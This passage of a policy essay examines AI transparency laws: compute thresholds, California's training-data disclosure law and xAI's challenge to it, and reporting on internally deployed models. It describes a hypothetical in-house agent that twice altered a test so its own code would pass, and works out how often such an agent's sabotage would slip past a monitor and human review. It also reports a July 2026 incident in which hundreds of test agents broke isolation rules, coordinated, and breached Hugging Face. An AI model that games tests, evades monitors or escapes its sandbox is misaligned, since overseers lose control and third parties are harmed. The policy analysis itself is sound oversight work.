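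Distillation opens a wider gap. Suppose the developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model that it never sells, then uses 5 × 10²⁵ to train Juniper, the model its customers use, to imitate the large one. The large model makes the company a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough, it must provide a framework and summaries of in-house risk. But it doesn't have to provide a transparency report on Juniper unless a court decides that the large model's training counts toward Juniper's total.

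Anthropic may be in a similar position. A commenter on backslashN's post noted that a statement about "most" models is consistent with the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. If so, Anthropic has to publish a framework, but only for those models. It owes no transparency report for the others. California and Illinois encourage it to report incidents involving them, but none of the three states requires it to, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about the risks from a developer's models does not cover them either. California's whistleblower protection is broader, applying to catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's foundation models of any size.

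The public may notice little difference, because Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. But it could publish less detailed cards for its smaller models, or none at all, without breaking these laws.

Outsiders also struggle to tell which models the laws cover, because the transparency report does not have to state the computing power. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for it, including many of the newest leading models. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says a handful of models exceed the threshold today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections may be too high, since Anthropic says outsiders have typically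 overestimated its computing power.

These duties don't apply to companies that only build on someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets the RAISE Act as excluding businesses that only use, host or license a model or build applications on it. The hospital with the appointment service has nothing to file, and the laws give it no right to information from Juniper's developer beyond what is public.

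*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update their computing-power thresholds and combine them with other measures. California's law allows for this, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered, which is hard if the company keeps secret how much computing power it used in training.

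Anthropic wants a lower threshold for training compute. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. The proposal is creditable, though a company that already publishes system cards would find the extra paperwork easier than a more secretive rival would.

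A threshold of 10²⁵ would match the EU's and cover many more of this year's models, but it would need revising fairly soon. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell threefold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of progress.

### The argument over verification

The case for laws like SB 53 starts from a shortage of evidence. Legislators who act too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but delay leaves the public exposed, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. Ziosi and colleagues favour letting companies design their own safety practices, since companies have much of the expertise, but requiring them to disclose their evidence and government bodies to check it. Legislators can then use what the state learns to guide later laws.

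The approach and its motto come from the 2025 California report, which Singer also helped write, so this is partly a defence of his own design. It is fairly candid, since Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

So far the state has mostly trusted developers rather than checked their claims. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a developer for making a false statement or failing to follow its own framework, but it gives neither the attorney general nor the Office of Emergency Services new power to demand test records or run the model. A case would have to begin with a whistleblower, an incident or a publicly visible contradiction. An outsider who reran Juniper's chemistry test might get a different result, but could not tell whether the published figure was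 false from the start or had since gone out of date.

Supporters of a narrow law have good arguments too. Such a law avoids "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", an aim stated in SB 53's findings. A company can estimate how much computing power it will use before it starts training, but it has to test a model to learn what the model can do. A high threshold for reporting incidents also keeps the Office of Emergency Services from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. And modest laws can pass. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 after heavy industry opposition but signed SB 53 a year later, and two large states have since copied it.

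These arguments support light duties better than they support the present threshold. Most of a year's models from one of the world's leading developers fall below 10²⁶, so the threshold benefits a large company. California could lower it to 10²⁵ and keep the $500 million revenue test, which would still exempt start-ups from the heavier duties. For verification, it could adopt Illinois's audit requirement and let the attorney general read the unredacted report in confidence. Neither change would make any more secrets public.

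### The first year of reports

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well California's incident reporting has worked, because individual reports are secret and the state's first anonymised report is due from 1 January 2027. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the break-in at Hugging Face, met the reporting threshold. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said relying on the 10²⁶ compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

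If the January report records no incidents, readers won't know whether the year was safe or the definition was too narrow. If it records one or two, the small number of covered companies will make anonymity difficult, and the office may leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security.

Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsors Bauer-Kahan's new bill, AB 1, said that SB 53 "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). AB 1 would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition would include the past summer's losses of control. The Office of Emergency Services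 could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, supports amending the law and wants it to cover more companies.

A threshold of one death or serious injury would cover far more cases, and some would turn out to have little to do with the model. That seems acceptable if the reports are confidential and only a few sentences long, but it would be much harder to justify if every report had to be public.

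### Sharing reports between states, and the federal question

A developer that serves customers in all three states may soon have to report the same incident three times. New York's law partly addresses this by letting the state's office share incident reports and summaries of in-house risk with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include the offices in California and Illinois. If the reporting periods in New York and California started on the same day and New York shared the report as soon as it arrived, California would learn of the incident at least 12 days before its own deadline. In the example of the disabled monitor, New York's period could start ten days earlier, so California could learn of the incident 22 days before its deadline. Officials could also compare what the company had told each of them.

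It is less certain that California and Illinois can share information with other states. Their laws list the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" as recipients, but do not mention other states.

Sharing reports between states could also make them less confidential. New York exempts a forwarded report from its own public-records law, but that law does not bind California agencies. California's exemption covers incident reports it receives under SB 53, and a copy from New York may not qualify. California would then have to rely on its general exemptions for trade secrets or security. The states should agree in writing on how to protect these reports before sharing any, because a single leak would give developers an excuse to write as little as possible.

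Congress could replace much of this arrangement. A Senate measure of September 2026 would have the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, enforce disclosure. A single federal enforcer could spare companies from filing in three states and would cover people in the other 47. But the measure uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, so it would miss the same models as the state laws.

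California and New York can each designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least roughly as strict as their own, and a company that meets it is then treated as meeting the state's reporting duty. Illinois accepts a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. A federal law limited to disclosure would not qualify, so the Illinois audit requirement would remain in force unless Congress expressly overrode it. The draft Great American AI Act might override it for three years, depending on whether a court considered a mandatory audit of safety paperwork to be regulation of how companies develop models.

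## Training data: public disclosure against trade secrecy

The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to disclose their training data. California covers that in a separate law, AB 2013, which xAI is asking the federal courts to block. Public disclosure is most contested for training data, partly because people outside the company made so much of it. Writers, illustrators and photographers want to know whether a developer used their work. Developers reply that much of the difference in quality between models comes from their choice of data. Security matters less here than for weights or filters, so the argument is mostly about property and money.

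### What California makes developers publish

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 3111* has required anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, free or paid, to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022.

The summary must cover twelve topics. The developer names the sources or owners of its datasets, explains how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and gives the types and number of data points, using ranges for datasets that keep changing. It states whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether it bought or licensed any of the data. It also describes any cleaning or processing, when the data was collected and first used, and any use of synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data.

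The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models, so a student who releases a chatbot has the same duty as OpenAI. It exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence. It also sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

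A developer must also have documentation online before it releases a "substantial modification", which the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3110* defines as any update that "materially changes" a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A change to any part of the service can therefore require documentation, even though the documentation covers only the training data. When Juniper gained web search on Tuesday, its developer may have needed to post documentation identical to Monday's. Wednesday's edit to the system prompt also involved no new data. Thursday's retrained filter did involve new data, but it is debatable whether the change was material. Friday's change might matter most, because if the developer trained the smaller model on different data, Monday's documentation now omitted the data behind a third of the answers.

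Customers can also count as developers under the law. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that the definition might cover a vast number of businesses that build on the leading models. If the hospital fine-tuned Juniper on old appointment messages, it might have to publish a summary of the training data. The law requires a summary of data "used by the developer", so the hospital could probably describe its own messages and leave the rest to Juniper's developer, but no court has settled this.

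### The EU's template

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, which providers write using the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). The provider identifies itself and the model, then gives the kinds of data and the overall size of the training data. The form for downstream companies omits the size, so if the public figure is precise enough, it could help the medical software company work out whether it has become a provider. The template also has a field for the summary's version, with links to earlier versions. AB 2013 has no equivalent, so a California developer could overwrite its old notice.

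Providers describe each kind of source separately, such as public datasets, private datasets, conversations with users, synthetic data and web pages, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The rules are most specific about the web. Providers must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content used for training*). They also name their crawlers, the programs that collect the pages, and say when they ran them.

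The cut-off favours large publishers. If a crawler visited two million domains, the provider would list 200,000 of them. The list would probably include a newspaper with decades of articles online but not an illustrator's site with 30 drawings. The developer could still have copied all 30, so the illustrator could not use the list to rule out copying.

### What companies have posted, and who can use it

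OpenAI and xAI have answered California's questions in general terms, according to Popular AI. OpenAI sorts its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI's document uses similarly broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. Anthropic has also posted a disclosure, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports the law.

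OpenAI's document covers its systems together, so a reader cannot tell which data went into which model. The description would also remain accurate for a new model trained on ten times as much data from the same four groups. California's requirement for a notice with each substantial modification achieves little if the notice is too general to go out of date.

More specific disclosures would help some readers a good deal, though not all in ways the developer would welcome.

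| Disclosure | Rights-holder | Researcher | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Public internet data" | Any work on an open website may be included | Almost nothing | Nothing new |
| Named datasets or websites | Where to look for a particular work | Missing languages and subjects; possible overlap with test questions | Sources it has not tried |
| Amount of data | Little | Whether scale might explain an ability | How much data it may need to catch up |
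| Collection dates | Which works appeared too late to be included | Which tests the model may have seen | How recent the data is |
| Cleaning and filtering | Whether the developer tried to remove pirated copies | Whether it removed hazardous material | Which methods to copy |

If a developer disclosed that it finished collecting a dataset in December 2024, an illustrator who published a drawing in March 2025 could rule that dataset out. Researchers need to know whether training data overlaps with test questions, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. AI researchers raised this problem, known as benchmark contamination, in a brief to the appeals court, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). On safety, CAIDP argues that removing certain training data is probably the best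 safeguard against a model helping with biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done it.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. It published its limited disclosure the next day, then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that it had not.

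The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a dispute over the pesticide maker Monsanto's data, that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out, so forced publication destroys it entirely. As an example, it said that many developers might get legal data from the courts' own websites, while a few also find less obvious collections, which rivals would obtain if they learned of them.

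Bernal found this too abstract. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI also conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It could fix this weakness by describing a real secret to the judge under seal.

Timing is a harder problem for xAI. It says it began investing in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and could not have expected to lose its secrets. That is fair for Grok-1, which it released that November. But in the Monsanto case, the Court found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after a statute had specified how the government could disclose it. xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, months after California enacted AB 2013. Developers that sell in the EU will also have to publish many of the same facts there,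 after which those facts will no longer be secret in California.

xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains three tests that courts might apply, and the outcome may depend on which one they choose. Strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, requires a compelling state interest and a narrowly tailored law. The intermediate *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a law no more extensive than necessary. The lenient *Zauderer* test allows the state to require disclosure of facts that are uncontroversial and reasonably related to its purpose, unless the burden is undue.

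xAI wants strict scrutiny. It says that consumers judge a model by its performance and that only competitors have the expertise to use details about datasets. California's attorney general calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" that helps people choose between products, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. In Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), supporters of the law compare the summary to an ingredient label. They mention parents choosing a chatbot for a child, artists who want to know whether a developer paid for their work, and companies worried about liability.

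Bernal agreed that this was probably commercial speech and wrote that xAI's claim about consumers strained credulity. But he applied *Central Hudson* rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only against misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to decide whether California had asked for more than it needed, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning on this claim.

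Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. California says that high-level summaries reveal no secrets, but a summary vague enough to reveal none may not help anyone choose a chatbot. xAI says that the same facts are useless to the public and valuable to rivals. That could be true of a filtering recipe, but it is hard to believe about a statement of whether the training data includes personal information.

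**Vagueness.** The law does not define "dataset" or say how long a summary should be. xAI argued that it could not know whether the state wanted 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal noted that xAI seemed to understand the word "dataset" when using it in its own complaint, and said that a list of topics need not be exhaustive to give fair warning.

xAI still has a practical grievance. California had declined to rule out enforcement against the company, and Bernal accepted that this gave it the right to sue. The state could remove much of the uncertainty by issuing a template, as the European Commission did, with a few worked examples of sufficient answers.

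xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his own court, and the law remains in force.

A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, but supporters of AB 2013 told Transformer they expected California to win. Sokhansanj and Arnold think laws that require companies to disclose facts are easier to defend than laws that require judgements. If courts agree, SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013, because it requires companies to assess catastrophic risks, while AB 2013 mostly requires facts about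 data.

### What the transparency index measures

xAI told the court that reports on how its models perform, which it publishes voluntarily, serve consumers better than data summaries would. Yet xAI came joint last in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, with 14 points out of 100.

For the index's first edition, in October 2023, the team scored ten companies on what they had already made public and let them contest the results before publication. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports, and some revealed new facts in them, according to Wan and colleagues. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition to 58 in the second, then fell in 2025. Public scoring seems to have encouraged disclosure for a while, but it did not stop companies from becoming more secretive later.

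A more basic criticism is that the index counts disclosures without verifying them. A developer that published a false list of its data sources could score as well as an honest one, because the scorers compare documents with indicators and never see the datasets. Incomplete lists are just as hard to detect. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training data. At a hearing in September 2026, the judge said that such a low number "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs could challenge the list because they were already in court, an opportunity that ordinary readers of a company's website don't have.

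### A full inventory for a regulator

One compromise would be for developers to give a regulator the full inventory in confidence and publish a summary. Juniper's developer might file 40,000 rows, each listing a source, the amount taken, the licence, the collection dates and the models trained on it, and publish two pages. The EU already lets the AI Office see more detail about training data than the public can, although the office has to ask for it.

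This would answer much of xAI's complaint about trade secrets, since the company objects that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark anything as confidential. It would also let officials check the public summary against the inventory. It might weaken the speech claim too, because Bernal distinguished reports to the government from disclosures aimed directly at the public, which normally face strict scrutiny unless they count as commercial speech. But xAI would still have to publish two pages against its will. It might well fight confidential reporting as well, since it has attacked a Ninth Circuit ruling on disclosures by drug companies in a Supreme Court brief (xAI, 2026).

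Rights-holders would gain the least. The illustrator wants to know whether 30 drawings were in the training data, and a file that only the regulator can read would not tell them. A bill before the California Legislature (2025) would go further by making developers document copyrighted materials used in training. A search service could let the illustrator submit a drawing and learn from the regulator whether it was in the data, without publishing the whole list. The search would have to match the image itself, because the developer might have copied it from somebody else's website. It would also have to be limited to people who can show that they own the work. Otherwise a rival could submit thousands of works and reconstruct much of the inventory from the replies.

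Some developers would resist even a search of their training data. xAI gives competition as its reason for secrecy, but a search that found a copyrighted work would also produce useful evidence for a copyright suit. Wanting to avoid such suits is a poor reason to refuse the search, even if it strongly motivates some developers.

Researchers could use a similar service to check for contamination. They would submit 500 test questions and learn only how many appeared in the training data. Studying bias or missing languages requires a broader view of the data, so some researchers would need access to the inventory under confidentiality rules.

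The regulator would need staff who understand datasets and can protect the files, since a single break-in could expose every developer's sources. It would also need a new inventory, tied to a model version, whenever a developer trained on new data. If Juniper's developer filed only once, the regulator could confirm that a drawing was missing from Monday's data but could not tell whether the smaller model brought in on Friday had been trained on it.

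## Models in training or used only inside the company

A training-data inventory that developers file only for models on sale would omit the ones they keep for internal use. System cards usually omit these models too, because developers normally publish the cards at release. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that California requires are the main exception so far, but the law largely lets companies decide what to include.

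### What a report at release misses

Developers usually use their most capable models internally first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April.

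Six weeks can easily fall between two quarterly reports. A company that filed on 20 February and 20 May could have first told the regulator about such a model six weeks after announcing it publicly.

In-house models can also do damage that a public chatbot cannot. They may have access to model weights, training code and safety tests, and staff may use versions without the usual filters. A faulty or malicious agent could sabotage research, help an employee misuse the model, or copy the weights outside the company.

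These risks grow as AI takes on more of the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's use of its programming agent, Codex, to monitor and debug Codex's own training, and Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. That increase need not make research four times as fast, but it suggests that the model was doing a good deal of the work.

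An agent that writes training code or generates training data can pass its faults on to the next model. The next model's system card might describe that model accurately without mentioning the agent. Companies may also become reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, since rivals could buy them. The most important models might then never be released, which is when most disclosure begins.

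### Reporting to governments and other developers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers start reporting before release, and divided the information by who could use it.

Only governments would receive the commercially sensitive information, which includes details of current and upcoming training runs (architecture, computing power, data, and training objectives and methods) and how people use the model or are likely to use it. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive safety test results and information about dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses, as well as the developer's safeguards, security standards and staff screening.

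Other developers would receive reports only if they also filed them. Suppose Juniper's developer found that a half-trained model could deceive the software monitoring it. The company would describe the behaviour to the government, the experts and rivals that also file reports, but only the government would learn how the company was training the model. Those rivals could then check their own models for the same behaviour.

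Kolt and colleagues admit that the two parts overlap. For example, a new method for making a model follow instructions is a safety measure that also improves the product. They do not settle whether rivals should receive it.

They would also share more security information than the IAPS guide by Delaney and colleagues, which recommends putting staff vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use the details. The annex seems safer, since a company can learn from an account of a successful attack on a rival without knowing how that rival vets its staff.

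The proposal does not settle when reports should be due. A deadline set a fixed number of days before release is easy to enforce but does not cover a model the company never releases. A threshold based on abilities would cover that model, but somebody has to test for those abilities first. President Biden's 2023 executive order based its threshold on computing power instead, requiring reports on the training of models that used more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

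### Four kinds of information about in-house models

Charnock and colleagues focus on what a report should contain. They define an internally deployed model by what it is used for, which includes AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the systems that support this work. A model counts even if the public can also use it, because a public model with permission to edit training code could do as much harm as a secret one.

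| Category | Examples of what to disclose | What outsiders gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on research and programming tests; share of the computing for running models that goes to in-house ones | Early signs that private models are pulling ahead | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | An idea of how far an accident could spread | Rivals learn working methods; the company attracts criticism |
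| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and logging; attempts to fool the monitors; results of tests for unintended goals | Evidence of whether the safeguards hold | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, learn how to get around them |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Assurance that staff can raise and handle problems | Weak procedures become known; companies excuse themselves by pointing to laxer rivals |

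They propose handling most of the risks by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A few items need other treatment. A company could tell regulators immediately which model family an in-house system belongs to and tell the public after a short delay. It could also report its use of computing power as a relative figure that hides the size of its budget.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator can still conclude that a company's practices are inadequate when reporting is confidential. Finding such practices is one of the reasons to have reporting, so this is hardly an argument against it.

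They suggest that companies unwilling to disclose everything start with four items: which worrying behaviours the company monitors for and how it would respond; how in-house models' abilities differ from those of public models; which safety measures apply; and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

The last item is particularly useful because regulators can track it over time. If the share falls from 60% in March to 20% in June, a regulator can tell without reading any code that human oversight has declined. But the figure does not measure the quality of the review, since an engineer who approves 100 changes an hour would raise the percentage without catching many problems.

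### One report for California, New York and the EU

The IAPS guide offers a single format for the in-house reports that California and New York require and for the EU's Code of Practice. It calls on companies to make two safety cases (structured arguments that the system is acceptably safe), one for AI misbehaviour and one for malicious insiders.

Each argument covers means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities needed to cause harm and hide it, and the evidence about them includes tests of hacking and research skills. Evidence about a model's motive might come from "honeypot" experiments, which give the model a chance to misbehave when it appears to be unwatched. Opportunity depends on permissions, monitoring and access controls.

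Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. The argument that it lacks the opportunity lasts longer if someone regularly tests the controls by attacking them. In the long run, the safety case may rest mainly on the model's lack of motive, which is hard to measure because models sometimes behave well only because they recognise a test.

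The company then asks whether the system poses a higher risk than any it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If it does, the company checks whether any of the three risk factors has increased since its last report. If one has, the company sends an update within 14 days. If none has, it reports once three months have passed.

The first question could leave out the public model with permission to edit training code. The guide's definition of internal use includes public models with "expanded access", but its list of reasons for putting a system in scope does not mention wider permissions, which a company should also count as a reason.

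The guide also bases its standard for in-house systems on how much risk they add to that of publicly available AI. This limits the report to dangers the company itself creates, but the standard loosens whenever someone releases a more dangerous public model.

### Whether the EU Act covers unreleased models

The legal basis for the EU part of the guide is less certain. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks from the models' development and use, but it does not specify whether "use" includes use by the provider. Delaney and colleagues say it arguably does, and rely mainly on the Code of Practice. The code defines use to include use by the company that signed it, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and requires protection against models that try to copy themselves outside the company or sabotage it.

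The Act's Recital 97 adds some support. It exempts a provider's own model from the duties if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. An agent that writes much of the training code for a commercial chatbot looks fairly essential to a product.

There is also a reasonable argument that the Act does not cover these models. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, a recital cannot override that exemption, and the code binds only its signatories. A company that sells nothing in the EU might not count as a provider. The case for coverage is therefore strongest for an in-house model that helps build or run something the company already sells in the EU, and weakest for an experimental model.

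Where the code does apply, the guide's 14 days may be too slow, because the code allows only five business days after internal approval.

### An example: a report on Alder

Suppose Juniper's developer has an unreleased research agent, Alder, that writes and tests training code. On 1 March the company completes a short risk report. The markings below apply the two papers' advice to invented facts.

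| Line in the report | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased agent writes and tests our training code | Public | People learn that the system exists, and rivals learn little |
| It is much better than Juniper at programming and hacking | Public | A general comparison warns of new abilities without explaining them |
| It is an early version of the model we plan to sell in June | Regulator only, until release | Rivals could adjust their own launches |
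| It uses 30% of our computing power for running models | Regulator only | Rivals might respond by speeding up their own automation |
| It works for up to nine hours without human steering | Regulator only | The figure shows how far an error could spread, but also reveals working methods |
| A human expert reviews 35% of its changes to training code | Public | Outsiders can follow the figure over time |
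| Our monitor caught 46 of 50 planted acts of sabotage | Regulator only | An insider, or Alder itself, could use details of the failures |
| Alder twice altered a test so that its own code would pass | Public | Other developers can look for the same behaviour |
| Alder may not change its own weights | Public | Staff and outsiders can hold the company to the rule |
| Sixty employees can use Alder, and eight can switch off its monitor | Regulator only, in the insider annex | The numbers help to judge the risk but would also interest a thief |
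| The names of those eight employees | Withheld | The regulator can assess the controls without them, and a leak would expose the employees to pressure |
| The text of the honeypot tests | Withheld, but available to inspectors on site | If the text reached training data, later models might recognise the tests |

The regulator can combine lines that reveal less on their own. The monitor misses 8% of sabotage, and nobody reviews 65% of the changes. If human reviewers catch everything they see and the attempts are spread at random, each attempt has a 0.08 × 0.65 = 5.2% chance of getting through. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

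1 − (1 − 0.052)¹⁰ ≈ 41%

If Alder could predict and avoid the changes that humans would review, the figure would rise to about 57%. A monitor with a 92% success rate may therefore be inadequate for an agent that gets many chances, though neither figure measures whether Alder would be motivated to attempt sabotage.

On 20 March the company lets Alder make small changes without review, and the share that humans check falls to 10%. The chance that one of ten random attempts succeeds rises from 41% to 53%. The IAPS guide would require an update by 3 April because Alder has more opportunity, even though its abilities have not changed. On a purely quarterly schedule, the regulator would not learn of the change until June.

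### The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation

Federal law could require such reports nationwide. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

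The group had set out a detailed version of the idea in August. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research and how humans oversaw it, with figures an auditor could check. They would report material changes within four business days, which in Alder's case would be more than a week before the IAPS deadline.

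ARI singles out automated research because it considers this the ability most likely to make AI progress too fast for any fixed schedule for revising safety standards. Its plan also treats in-house use as deployment. Government examiners would check in-house models against binding standards, and in an emergency senior officials could order a halt to training or in-house use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

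The computing threshold has the same weakness as in the state laws, although the regulator would have to review it regularly. This weakness may affect the research filings less, because they describe how a company works. Once one large model brought a company under the rules, the company's filings could also cover smaller agents.

The public would see only a yearly report that combines the companies' figures. If five companies reported that humans reviewed 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 5% of changes, the average of 61% would hide the company that most needed attention. Publishing the range as well would reveal the problem without naming the company.

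In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups said that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both in-house use and release. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has also recommended that Congress pass a law requiring companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research.

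### Secrecy, cost and speed

The case for secrecy is stronger for unreleased models, because rivals cannot buy and test them. If rivals learned that a company had moved half its computing power to automated research, they could hurry to do the same. Disclosing such figures only to regulators addresses most of these concerns, provided that regulators can protect them. Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities that a government recipient needs.

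A duty to report bad results may also discourage companies from looking for them. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting, and giving rivals and experts anonymized versions of the reports. This protection should cover only the reporting itself. A company that reports a dangerous flaw but leaves it in place should still be liable if somebody gets hurt.

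Nobody has published a good estimate of the cost of this reporting. Charnock and colleagues did not calculate the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its in-house models and set up a reporting process. Later reports can reuse test results that are still valid. The list seems worth having regardless, since a company can hardly control the agents with access to its training code if it does not know which ones they are.

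The speed of change is harder to deal with, because in-house models go through short-lived variants and have no launch date to show when a report is due. The IAPS guide lets a company report on its riskiest variant and explain why the argument covers the others, which avoids a separate report for every experiment. But small changes add up, so companies should compare each new version with the one in their last report instead of the previous week's. An agent that improves by 3% a week will be about 43% better after 12 weeks, although no single week's change looks significant.

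Frequent updates could lead to hurried reports, and a regulator cannot tell from the text alone whether a report is true. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published safety frameworks give others a record to use against them. This is optimistic for confidential figures, which outsiders cannot contradict because they never see them.

Outside testing has already found problems that a company had missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its in-house agents and found several new vulnerabilities. For an assessment it published in May 2026, METR also got access to the strongest in-house models at four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four have therefore let an outsider examine their models at least once before the public knew what the models could do.

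## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: what outsiders were told and shown

Two months after METR published that assessment, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of this model and a commercial one, GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into parts of its production systems and copied private code and data.

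### Who learned what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | Suspicious network activity came from a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
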